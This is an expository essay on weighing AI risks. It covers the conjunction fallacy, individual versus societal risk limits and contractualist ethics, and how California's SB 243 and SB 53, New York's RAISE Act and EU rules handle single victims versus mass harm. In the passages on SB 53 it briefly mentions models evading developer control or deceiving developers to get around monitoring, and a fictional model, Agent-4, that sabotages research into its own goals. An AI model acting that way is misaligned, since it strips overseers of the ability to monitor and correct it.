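Imagining particular events can help people find harms, but it can also distort their sense of how likely those harms are. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. They asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year, and asked others about an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than a thousand people. The typical estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the one caused by an earthquake, although the first category includes the second.

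Experts can make this mistake too. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put a similar question to people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would break down. Another group estimated the probability that relations would break down for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

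The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, so it can't exceed the chance of the first alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a long national blackout in the next twenty years. Suppose also that half of such blackouts would involve an AI model stolen by criminals, and that a third of those would happen in winter. A scenario with both details has a probability of 10% × ½ × ⅓, or about 1.7%. A reader who finds the stolen model and the freezing homes convincing may still think the scenario is more than 10% likely.

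Adding a victim doesn't always have this drawback. If a dialysis patient dies in the scenario, its probability hardly changes, because a long blackout would almost certainly kill some dialysis patients. If the victim is a particular patient in Leeds, the probability drops sharply, but an analyst who wants to know about blackouts can ignore that drop. The most misleading details are usually those about how the disaster came about. A takeover story with a named company, a theft and a committee vote contains many of these, whether or not it includes a victim.

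The chatbot survey may show a related effect. Participants thought most of the failures and consequences in its scenarios were likely. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier survey that asked about chatbot risks more abstractly, in which people thought most of them unlikely. They suspect that concrete situations made the risks easier to relate to. But the two surveys differed in other ways, and many of the everyday failures in the scenarios really are common, so the higher estimates need not be mistaken. Detail also doesn't always make people much more worried. In Ward's experiment, stories about individuals increased concern only very slightly.

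Analysts can keep the benefit of scenarios and avoid much of this problem by estimating the probability of the broad event before anyone reads a story about it. In the blackout example, they would first agree on 10%, then divide it among stolen models, accidents, hostile states and causes nobody has thought of. Even a very convincing winter story could then only increase its share of the 10%. If the story reveals a cause they had overlooked, they can raise the total, but they have to do so openly and give a reason.

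## How should a large risk to a few people be weighed against a small risk to everyone?

Even if analysts agreed on the probability of every AI scenario, they would still have to decide whether a serious danger to a few people should come before a slight danger to everyone. Safety engineers have faced this question for decades in deciding how close people may live to a chemical plant, or how high to build a dike. They use two separate measures. *Individual risk* is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a given person. *Societal risk* is how often we should expect the hazard to kill at least a given number of people in one event.

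The total number of expected deaths can grow while each person's risk stays the same. *Safety Standards*, a page from a TU Delft textbook, gives the example of a car with a technical fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody each year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, we would expect one death in a century. With 10 million, we would expect 100 deaths a year, and the public might no longer accept the risk, although each car is as safe as before.

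### How engineers calculate the two risks

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates both kinds of risk and still relies on the framework in its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Under its guidelines, a worker's risk of death should be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year, and a member of the public's no more than 1 in 10,000. HSE treats anything above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below 1 in a million a year, it usually asks for nothing further. In between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it was worth.

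HSE generally calculates these figures for a *hypothetical person* in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a healthy worker who handles a chemical for exactly forty hours a week. It usually needs several such people, one for each exposed group. So individual risk does start from a person, but HSE chooses that person for their exposure rather than their personal story.

The answer can depend on which group the risk is averaged over. In the later 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year across the whole population of Great Britain, which is below the level of risk that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, many of them young, in much more danger than the average person. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

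For societal risk, engineers often begin with expected deaths:

*expected deaths per year = Σ (yearly frequency of each event × deaths in that event)*

Suppose a chemical plant has two kinds of accident: one kills 5 people and happens once in 100 years on average, and the other kills 200 and happens once in 10,000 years. Its expected deaths are 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 a year. That figure doesn't show how bad a single accident could be, so engineers also draw an *F-N curve*, where F(N) is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. For this plant, F(5) is 0.0101, because both kinds of accident kill at least five people, while F(100) is 0.0001.

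Regulators can then draw a limit line that the curve should stay below:

*F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ*

C sets how strict the line is for a single death, and *a* sets how much stricter it gets as deaths increase. If *a* = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Frequency times deaths is then the same everywhere on the line, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. If *a* = 2, the accident must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls a line with *a* = 1 risk neutral and a line with *a* = 2 risk averse.

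HSE's limit for a major industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from the chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites, treated this limit as one point on a line with *a* = 1, which makes C 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. The Dutch line for industrial installations has a C of 0.001 and an *a* of 2.

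### Three invented hazards

Suppose a country of 100 million people faces three AI hazards. Hazard A is a tool that recommends drug doses for one million patients and kills 200 of them a year, one at a time. Hazard B is a virus that somebody could design with AI. Each year there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that it gets out and kills 20 million people. In Hazard C, people gradually lose their say over how the country is run but live as long as before.

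A and B both cause 200 expected deaths a year. A patient who uses the dosing tool has a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying from it in a given year. Anyone in the country has a 2 in a million chance of dying from the virus (1 in 100,000 × 1/5).

| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 200 | 200 | 0 | A and B tie |
| Individual risk among those exposed | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | 0 | A, by a factor of 100 |
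| Individual risk averaged over the country | 2 in a million | 2 in a million | 0 | A and B tie |
| Times over the line 0.01 / N | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | A and B tie |
| Times over the line 0.001 / N² | 200,000 | 4 trillion | 0 | B, by a factor of 20 million |

By HSE's individual limits for the public, the dosing tool's risk is twice the tolerable maximum, and the virus's is close to negligible. By the steeper line, the virus is worse by a factor of 20 million, although the hazards are the same in both rows. That factor is the number of people the virus would kill, because raising *a* from 1 to 2 multiplies each hazard's score by its deaths per event. Setting *a* to 1.5 would put the virus ahead by a factor of about 4,500.

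The limit lines were also never meant for events this large. Under the steeper one, an event that kills 20 million people should happen no more than once in 400 quadrillion years, roughly 30 million times the age of the universe. No one could show that any hazard meets that standard. HSE warns that its own criterion may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Taken literally, that criterion would allow the virus, which would kill 50 or more people twenty times less often than the limit allows.

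Evans and Verlander (1997) raise a deeper objection to limit lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* They argue that the lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Under the line 0.01 / N, a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people fails if that accident has a yearly chance of 1.1 in 10,000, which is 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another plant, whose curve runs 1% below the line from one death to a thousand, passes with about 0.074 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many.

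Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents. In its now-withdrawn guide, HSE similarly preferred to use expected deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight. HSE also told inspectors not to enforce risk reductions on the grounds of societal risk alone, so a site could score badly on societal risk and face only a request for voluntary improvements.

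Another method gives large accidents extra weight without setting a threshold. The Dutch committee that advises on flood defences proposed adding three standard deviations of yearly deaths to the expected number. If the dosing tool's deaths are independent, A scores about 242 and B about 190,000. B still comes first, but by a factor of nearly 800 instead of 20 million, so the size of its lead depends on the formula chosen to express a dislike of large accidents. TU Delft's worked example finds almost no gap between a frequent small accident and a rare large one, but only because its formula treats people killed in the same accident as if they died independently.

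Hazard C scores zero on all of these measures because they count deaths. An analyst could include it by setting an exchange rate between lost influence and death. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the whole country permanently loses its influence. If that loss is a hundredth as bad for each person as dying, C is equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths a year and ranks first. If it is a thousandth as bad, C is equivalent to 100 and ranks last. HSE notes that there are no agreed weights even for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, so it is hard to see how an analyst would choose a weight for lost influence.

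### Applying the measures to frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that the companies building the most capable AI models adopt limits of this kind, which state how much risk is too much in terms of likelihood and severity. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they would use these limits mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. They also note that choosing a criterion means taking an ethical position, which people rarely make explicit. Risk thresholds tend to favour counting total harms and benefits, but they can be adjusted. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

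*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no AI developer that explicitly set a tolerable level of risk as probability times severity. Even that standard would rate A and B equally. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds, and many increasingly rely on *marginal risk*, which is how much a model changes the risk compared with some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, risk can build up unnoticed. Ten releases that each raise a patient's risk by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6.

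Uncertainty makes the comparison harder still. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because AI has little history to draw on. Hospitals could count the deaths from the dosing tool, but if experts could say only that the virus has a yearly chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, its expected deaths would be anywhere from 20 to 2,000 a year. A and B come out equal only because the example assumes an exact probability for the virus, which nobody would have in practice.

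Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, tries to apply the limit line itself to AI, reasoning that more capable AI can do more damage, so the acceptable probability of a catastrophe must shrink towards zero as capability grows. That follows only if the damage can grow without bound, but the number of deaths can't exceed the world's population of about eight billion.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a similar problem, observing that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make severity look infinite in a standard safety assessment. A 1 in 10 chance of extinction and a 1 in a billion chance would then get the same score, so the assessment couldn't rank them. The paper suggests the British rule of reducing risk until the cost of further steps would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so an assessor has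 to put a finite number on the catastrophe before either method works.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, treat the choice between individual and societal measures of risk as political. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. On Starr's individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He thought autocracies and armies gave too much weight to the societal scale in order to protect the regime, while democracies used a mixture. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now invoke an arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards in military systems, which would be a shift towards the societal scale that Starr associated with autocracies.

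They are right to warn about who sets the limits, because a company that profits from the dosing tool shouldn't decide how many patients the tool may kill. But a concern with totals isn't autocratic in itself. Britain and the Netherlands both limit large accidents to protect the people who live near the plants.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to find "concentrated" harms. It measures how far incidents cluster at particular levels of severity. It would not show whether the same few people bear most of the risk, so it would not identify hazards like A.

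### The case for adding up

Someone who believes in *aggregation* adds the harms to different people into one total. On this view, a death is equally bad whoever dies and however many others die that day. A and B therefore matter equally, and the country should spend its money where it will save the most lives. If £10 million could either halve the deaths from the dosing tool or cut the chance of the virus by a third, the country should spend it on the tool, which would save an expected 100 lives a year instead of about 67.

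A thought experiment supports this. A citizen who doesn't know whether she uses the dosing tool would put her chance of dying from each hazard at 2 in a million, so she would have no reason to fear one more than the other. If everyone chose from that position, they would all want the policy that prevents the most deaths.

Aggregation can also sensibly explain why large disasters might deserve extra weight. For the people who die, dying alongside 20 million others is probably no worse than dying alone. But a country that lost a fifth of its population in one month might also lose its hospitals, its food supply and its government, and more people would die as a result. An analyst can estimate those deaths and add them to B's total. This is better than squaring N because other people can dispute the estimate.

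The standard objection to adding up harms and benefits is that many small benefits can outweigh one person's agony. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we add up the viewers' annoyance, the staff should leave him there when the audience is large enough. Most people think the staff should free him however many are watching.

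A and B both involve deaths, so this objection doesn't apply to them directly. It matters more when someone compares one patient's death with a slight inconvenience to millions of users, which might well happen in an analysis of the dosing tool's benefits.

### One person's complaint at a time

Under Scanlon's alternative, *contractualism*, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so their objections can't be added together. Jones's objection to the shocks is stronger than any single viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so on this view we should stop the shocks.

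Risk complicates this, because before an accident nobody knows who will have the strongest complaint. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends *ex ante* contractualism, which judges each person's complaint by their prospects before the event. Suppose a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine, but every child's parents could reasonably prefer it. If doctors knew which 1,000 children would die, those children would have an overwhelming complaint.

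This view ranks the two hazards in the same order as individual risk does. A patient with a 2 in 10,000 chance of dying has the strongest complaint against leaving the dosing tool alone, while the strongest complaint against ignoring the virus comes from someone with a 2 in a million chance. The tool therefore comes first, and would even if the virus threatened a country ten times as large with the same risk to each person.

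Frick tests the view on a case in which one miner is trapped underground, and rescuing him would use up money that could otherwise make the mine safer and save more lives later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety work would lower the yearly risk of death for each of 100 miners by two percentage points. It would save two lives on average, and the rescue would save one. On this view, the rescue should go ahead because the trapped miner has the strongest complaint. He faces certain death, while nobody else's chance of survival would rise by more than two percentage points. Frick thinks morality involves more than individual complaints, so a large enough difference in the number of lives saved could still justify choosing the safety work.

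The contractualist argument gives a moral reason to favour the trapped man that doesn't depend on anyone's sympathy for him, so the failed replications of the identifiable victim effect don't undermine it. Contractualists care about how much risk one person bears, and identifying someone matters mainly when it reveals that risk. A patient named on a hospital's list may have a one in a million chance of dying, while an unknown stowaway on a sinking ship may be certain to die.

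Public health has the same conflict. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of a heart attack and a million others each have a 0.1% chance, the second group will have about ten times as many heart attacks. John finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases, but doubts that it can fit all of them. In *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, Frick discusses the same choice in HIV policy, between treating people who are already ill and preventing new infections.

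### When is "before the event"?

The mine example shows a serious weakness in judging by prospects. On the day before the collapse, each of the 100 miners is equally likely to be the one who gets trapped. A rule of always paying for rescues improves each miner's chance of survival by one percentage point, and a rule of paying for safety improves it by two, so every miner should prefer the safety rule. Yet a day later, judging by prospects favors the rescue. Regulators normally make rules well before accidents happen, so this objection gives them a strong reason to choose prevention.

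Prospects also depend on what people know. Suppose the dosing tool kills only patients with a rare gene. While no one knows this, a million patients each have a small complaint. If a laboratory identifies the 200 who will die this year, each of them has a complaint as strong as the trapped miner's, though the tool is no more dangerous than before. A company could therefore keep complaints small by never investigating whom its product harms. A moral theory should not create that incentive, and it would be worse for a regulation to do so.

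Michael Otsuka tries to avoid this in his chapter of the same volume. He argues that if we know someone will die, we shouldn't discount that person's complaint merely because we don't know who it is. On this view, the chance that somebody will be killed is what matters. The dosing tool is practically certain to kill somebody this year, and the virus has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, which puts A ahead by a factor of 100,000. The argument explains why we should count unidentified victims, but it isn't enough to rank catastrophes. If the chance of somebody being killed were all that mattered, a virus that might kill 20 million people would rank no higher than one equally likely to kill a single person.

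Another objection concerns deliberately using people. A policy of seizing a few people at random for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before anyone is chosen, if the experiments would save many more. Frick answers that each step of a policy must be justifiable to each person at the time, and the experiment isn't justifiable to the people seized for it. That seems right about the experiments, but it also means that good prospects at the start aren't enough to justify a policy.

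Even when a risk was fair to take, someone may still owe something to the people it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why. On that view, if a patient's prospects justified the dosing tool and she then dies from it, her family has no complaint to base a claim on, though most people would think the company owes them something.

### Using both limits

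These arguments make it hard to accept any one ranking. Judging by individual complaints gives too little weight to the 20 million, and adding up deaths would let the dosing tool go on killing its patients if enough other people benefited. Regulators have a practical compromise. In the Dutch approach to flood protection that TU Delft describes, engineers calculate one limit from individual risk, another from societal risk and a third from costs and benefits, then apply the strictest. The individual limit usually determines how strong a dike must be where a flood would kill only a few people, and the societal limit does so where it would kill many.

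Under such a system the country would have to reduce both A and B, for different reasons, but it would still have to decide which to pay for first. The country can order the company to withdraw the dosing tool until it is safer, at little public expense. Most of the money should probably go toward the virus, because no single company can withdraw it.

### Extinction, future people and lost influence

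Extinction narrows the gap between the two moral views, because every living person has a complaint against it. Suppose a fourth hazard would kill all 100 million people in the country. An aggregator puts it ahead of the dosing tool if its yearly probability is above 2 in a million, the point at which it causes more than 200 expected deaths. An ex ante contractualist does so only above 2 in 10,000, the point at which it endangers each person more than the tool endangers anyone. The two views disagree only when the probability is between those figures. Anyone who thinks AI has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone this year can therefore put extinction ahead of the tool without choosing between them. A risk that high would also exceed HSE's individual limit for the public, so no F-N curve would be needed to rule it out.

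The views also differ over people who don't exist yet. If everyone dies, the people who would have been born later never exist, and it is hard to see how they could complain. An aggregator can still count the happy lives lost. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between the first war and peace. A strict contractualist can't appeal to complaints from the unborn, but she could still object to the deaths of the living, or accept that humanity's survival matters for reasons that don't depend on anyone's complaint.

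Hazard C is the hardest to fit in. One vote almost never decides an election among tens of millions of voters. If Denise, the invented claims handler, has lost only her tiny chance of casting the deciding vote, her complaint is weaker than a viewer's about the interrupted match. But she could complain that people in her position can no longer remove whoever governs them. Every citizen has that complaint, and it is no weaker because millions share it.

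Even this doesn't cover the power to strike, which Denise and her colleagues held only as a group. Their union could complain about losing it, but under Scanlon's theory only individuals' complaints count. An aggregator could include the wages that strikes used to win, but would miss the loss of the power itself if employers happened to stay generous.

The Dutch approach may help here too, because setting separate limits doesn't require deciding how much lost influence is as bad as a death. A country could limit A by the risk to each patient and B by the size of the disaster. For C, it could require courts and tax offices to test every year whether they can work without AI. Any office that failed would have to change its system, whether or not anyone there had been hurt.

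## Do AI laws and company safety rules respond to individual victims or to totals of harm?

AI laws address both individual victims and totals of harm, but mostly in separate statutes. In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one of each about two weeks apart. SB 53 concerns disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while SB 243 lets one person sue over an injury from a chatbot. This somewhat resembles the Dutch practice of limiting individual and societal risk separately, but neither California law sets a probability, and many harms fall outside both.

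### Where each rule begins

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that respond like a human and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It requires operators to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A single person who suffers "injury in fact" because an operator broke the rules can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

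SB 53 covers frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

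New York's RAISE Act began with a higher number, and in December 2025 it applied to 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this version follows California's law much more closely and that the threshold is now more than 50 people. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed, had a threshold of more than 100.

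The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach, or by its foreseeable effects on such things as public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, rather than by a number of deaths. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A small model that half the employers in a country used to screen job applicants could therefore discriminate on an enormous scale and still fall outside the definition. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which helps developers comply, singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

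Hacker and colleagues think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess several kinds of risk, including harm to fundamental rights, elections and children.

Company rules have tended to start with larger disasters. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework dealt with severe harm, which it defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied that year mainly on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. OpenAI handled distress in individual users separately, for example through parental controls introduced in September 2025. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic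 risks as the law defines them, so they must plan for much smaller disasters than OpenAI had described.

| Rule | What it covers | Where it begins |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Injury from an operator's violation of the chatbot rules | One injured person |
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | Disasters that a frontier model helps to cause in one of three ways | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
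| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Catastrophic risk, as in SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Wide effects of the most advanced general-purpose models | No number of victims; the Act presumes high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ training operations |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks from very large platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly users |
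| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Severe harm from advanced capabilities | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |

The two EU thresholds are based on the number of users or computing operations rather than the amount of harm. This makes them easier to apply before anything has gone wrong, because a regulator can count users or operations but can only guess how many people a model might kill.

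### What a count of deaths leaves out

The hypothetical dosing tool that kills 200 patients a year would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Its patients die one at a time, so no single incident kills more than 50. A court might conceivably treat one flaw in the software as a single incident, but the tool still wouldn't qualify, because it wouldn't have helped anyone make a weapon, committed anything like a crime without supervision, or evaded anyone's control. The hypothetical virus that could kill 20 million people would count if a frontier model had given expert-level help in making it. The definition treats a virus that could kill 51 people the same way, whereas an engineer's F-N curve would distinguish the two by the number of deaths.

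Neither Californian law covers gradual disempowerment. It can happen without killing anyone or damaging property, and lost wages would be hard to present as property damage. Denise, the invented claims handler, could not sue under SB 243 because no companion chatbot injured her.

SB 53 covers some smaller harms through its reporting rules. Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and a single injury can qualify if it results from a stolen model or a loss of control. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. This rule would probably apply to Agent-4, the model in *AI 2027* that sabotages research into its own goals.

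China's theft of Agent-2 in the same story would not qualify by itself, because the theft of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause harm as one of the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. That seems a mistake for a law about catastrophes, because a stolen model might be harmless for a year and then help someone make a weapon, and the state would have lost a year in which to prepare.

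Databases of AI incidents have lower thresholds. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, as well as near misses. The OECD's 2024 definition also includes violations of human rights, harm to communities, and harm from a series of events. The dosing tool would belong in both. But both projects rely heavily on news reports and can only record things that have happened, and nothing a journalist could report happens in the week when a strike stops threatening Denise's employer.

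### Why a lawsuit needs somebody in particular

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued in 2021 that AI rules concentrate too much on individuals. She distinguished *individual harm*, which damages one person's interests, from *collective harm*, which damages a group's interests, and *societal harm*, which damages an interest that everyone in a society shares.

Facial recognition can cause individual, collective and societal harm. If police arrest a woman because of a false match, she suffers individual harm. If the software misidentifies people with dark skin more often than others, it harms them collectively. If people stop going to protests because cameras can identify them, society becomes less free, even for those who never wanted to protest. Hacker and colleagues use "collective harm" to mean harm that exceeds the sum of its effects on individuals, which is closer to what Smuha calls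 societal harm.

Lawsuits work best for someone like the woman who was arrested, because she can say who hurt her, how, and what she lost, and a court can order somebody to pay. American federal courts generally require claimants to show a concrete injury of their own. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided a case about TransUnion, a credit agency whose software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for this because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, but it rejected the same claim from the other 6,332, whose misleading files had stayed inside the company.

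All 8,185 people faced the same risk, and the company made the same mistake about each of them. If a risk of harm was not enough for the 6,332 to sue, it is hard to see how someone could sue over a small increase in the chance of human extinction, or over living in a country where strikes no longer work. Smuha looked to environmental law for remedies because it often lets members of the public demand information and challenge decisions without first showing that they were personally harmed.

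### Two families and two laws

California's SB 243 began with the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, arguing that the chatbot's design had contributed to his death. State senator Steve Padilla and a colleague introduced the bill on 30 January 2025.

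The official record shows that Sewell's death led to the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, quotes Padilla's reasons for the bill, which include the death of a teenager in Florida. *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, records that Garcia called for the bill at a press conference with Padilla and testified for it at several hearings.

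Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The dates in Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* show that the bill was already before the legislature when he died, so his death can't have prompted it. But after learning of the case in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature to stress the need for safeguards.

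It is much harder to tell whether the letter changed any votes. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 in June, before the case was public, and passed the final version by 33 to 3 in September. But the Assembly had "significantly" narrowed the bill in between, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), and that would also have won votes.

The narrowing removed third-party audits and a ban on encouraging people to use a chatbot more. The April version would also have required operators to report how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject. The final law instead requires them to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. An operator whose software fails to detect distress could therefore report few referrals even if many users were suicidal.

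Some opponents thought the case for the bill relied too little on totals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends free speech online, objected that it wasn't clear chatbot addiction was of "such a magnitude" as to justify restricting everyone's speech, including adults'. This objection is reasonable when a law starts from individual cases, because two deaths can show that something is dangerous but not how common the danger is.

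The families' losses were not enough to make every proposal law. Mealey's' *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have required chatbots to be unable to encourage behavior such as self-harm or disordered eating.

Much of what legislators lost that year returned in 2026 in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, and the legislators who wrote it say they worked with families throughout. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 10 September, and Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that most of its requirements begin in July 2027.

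Operators will have to work out each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it, and independent auditors will send their findings to the state's attorney general. Operators will also be liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent several kinds of output, including excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family.

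The documents show that the deaths gave legislators reasons they cited and witnesses they relied on, and that Adam Raine's case gave the second law its name. But nobody can say whether the bills would have passed without the two families.

### SB 53 had no victim

SB 53 went to the same governor without testimony from bereaved parents, because the harm at the centre of the bill had not happened. In 2024 he vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes from the largest models, and then asked a group of experts to write a policy framework. They published their final report in June 2025, and SB 53 put its recommendations into law. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and its supporters included labour and civil society organisations as well as Anthropic.

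The lack of a victim doesn't seem to have lost the bill many votes, since it had passed the Senate earlier by 37 to 0. Its requirements may matter more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls its approach "very light-touch". Developers have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must manage them. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law counts as a large developer. SB 243, by contrast, gives injured people their own right to sue.

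Both bills lost their independent audit requirements in 2025. Within a year, a law named after a boy who had died restored the requirement for chatbots. We would expect this if victims help a rule's supporters try again after a defeat. But this is only one comparison, and auditing chatbots for children is probably easier to vote for than auditing the state's most valuable companies for dangers that many voters have never heard of.

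### Does concern about catastrophe take resources from people harmed now?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of algorithms on people, say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people rank them. If an analyst multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, they argue, no injury to anyone alive today can outweigh the result. They also note that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety.

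Their criticism of the multiplication is good, and it applies to any institution that ranks risks that way. But the laws above don't rank risks that way. SB 53 covers a disaster that seriously injures 51 people, and its definition doesn't mention future generations. The funding figure shows that safety research got a lot of money, but it doesn't show that people harmed by AI would otherwise have got it, since a donor who gave up on preventing extinction might have bought malaria nets instead.

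Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

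They find little support for either premise. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, dominated policy debates usually by playing risks down. They also note that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. They accept that there are some real trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend money cleaning their training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

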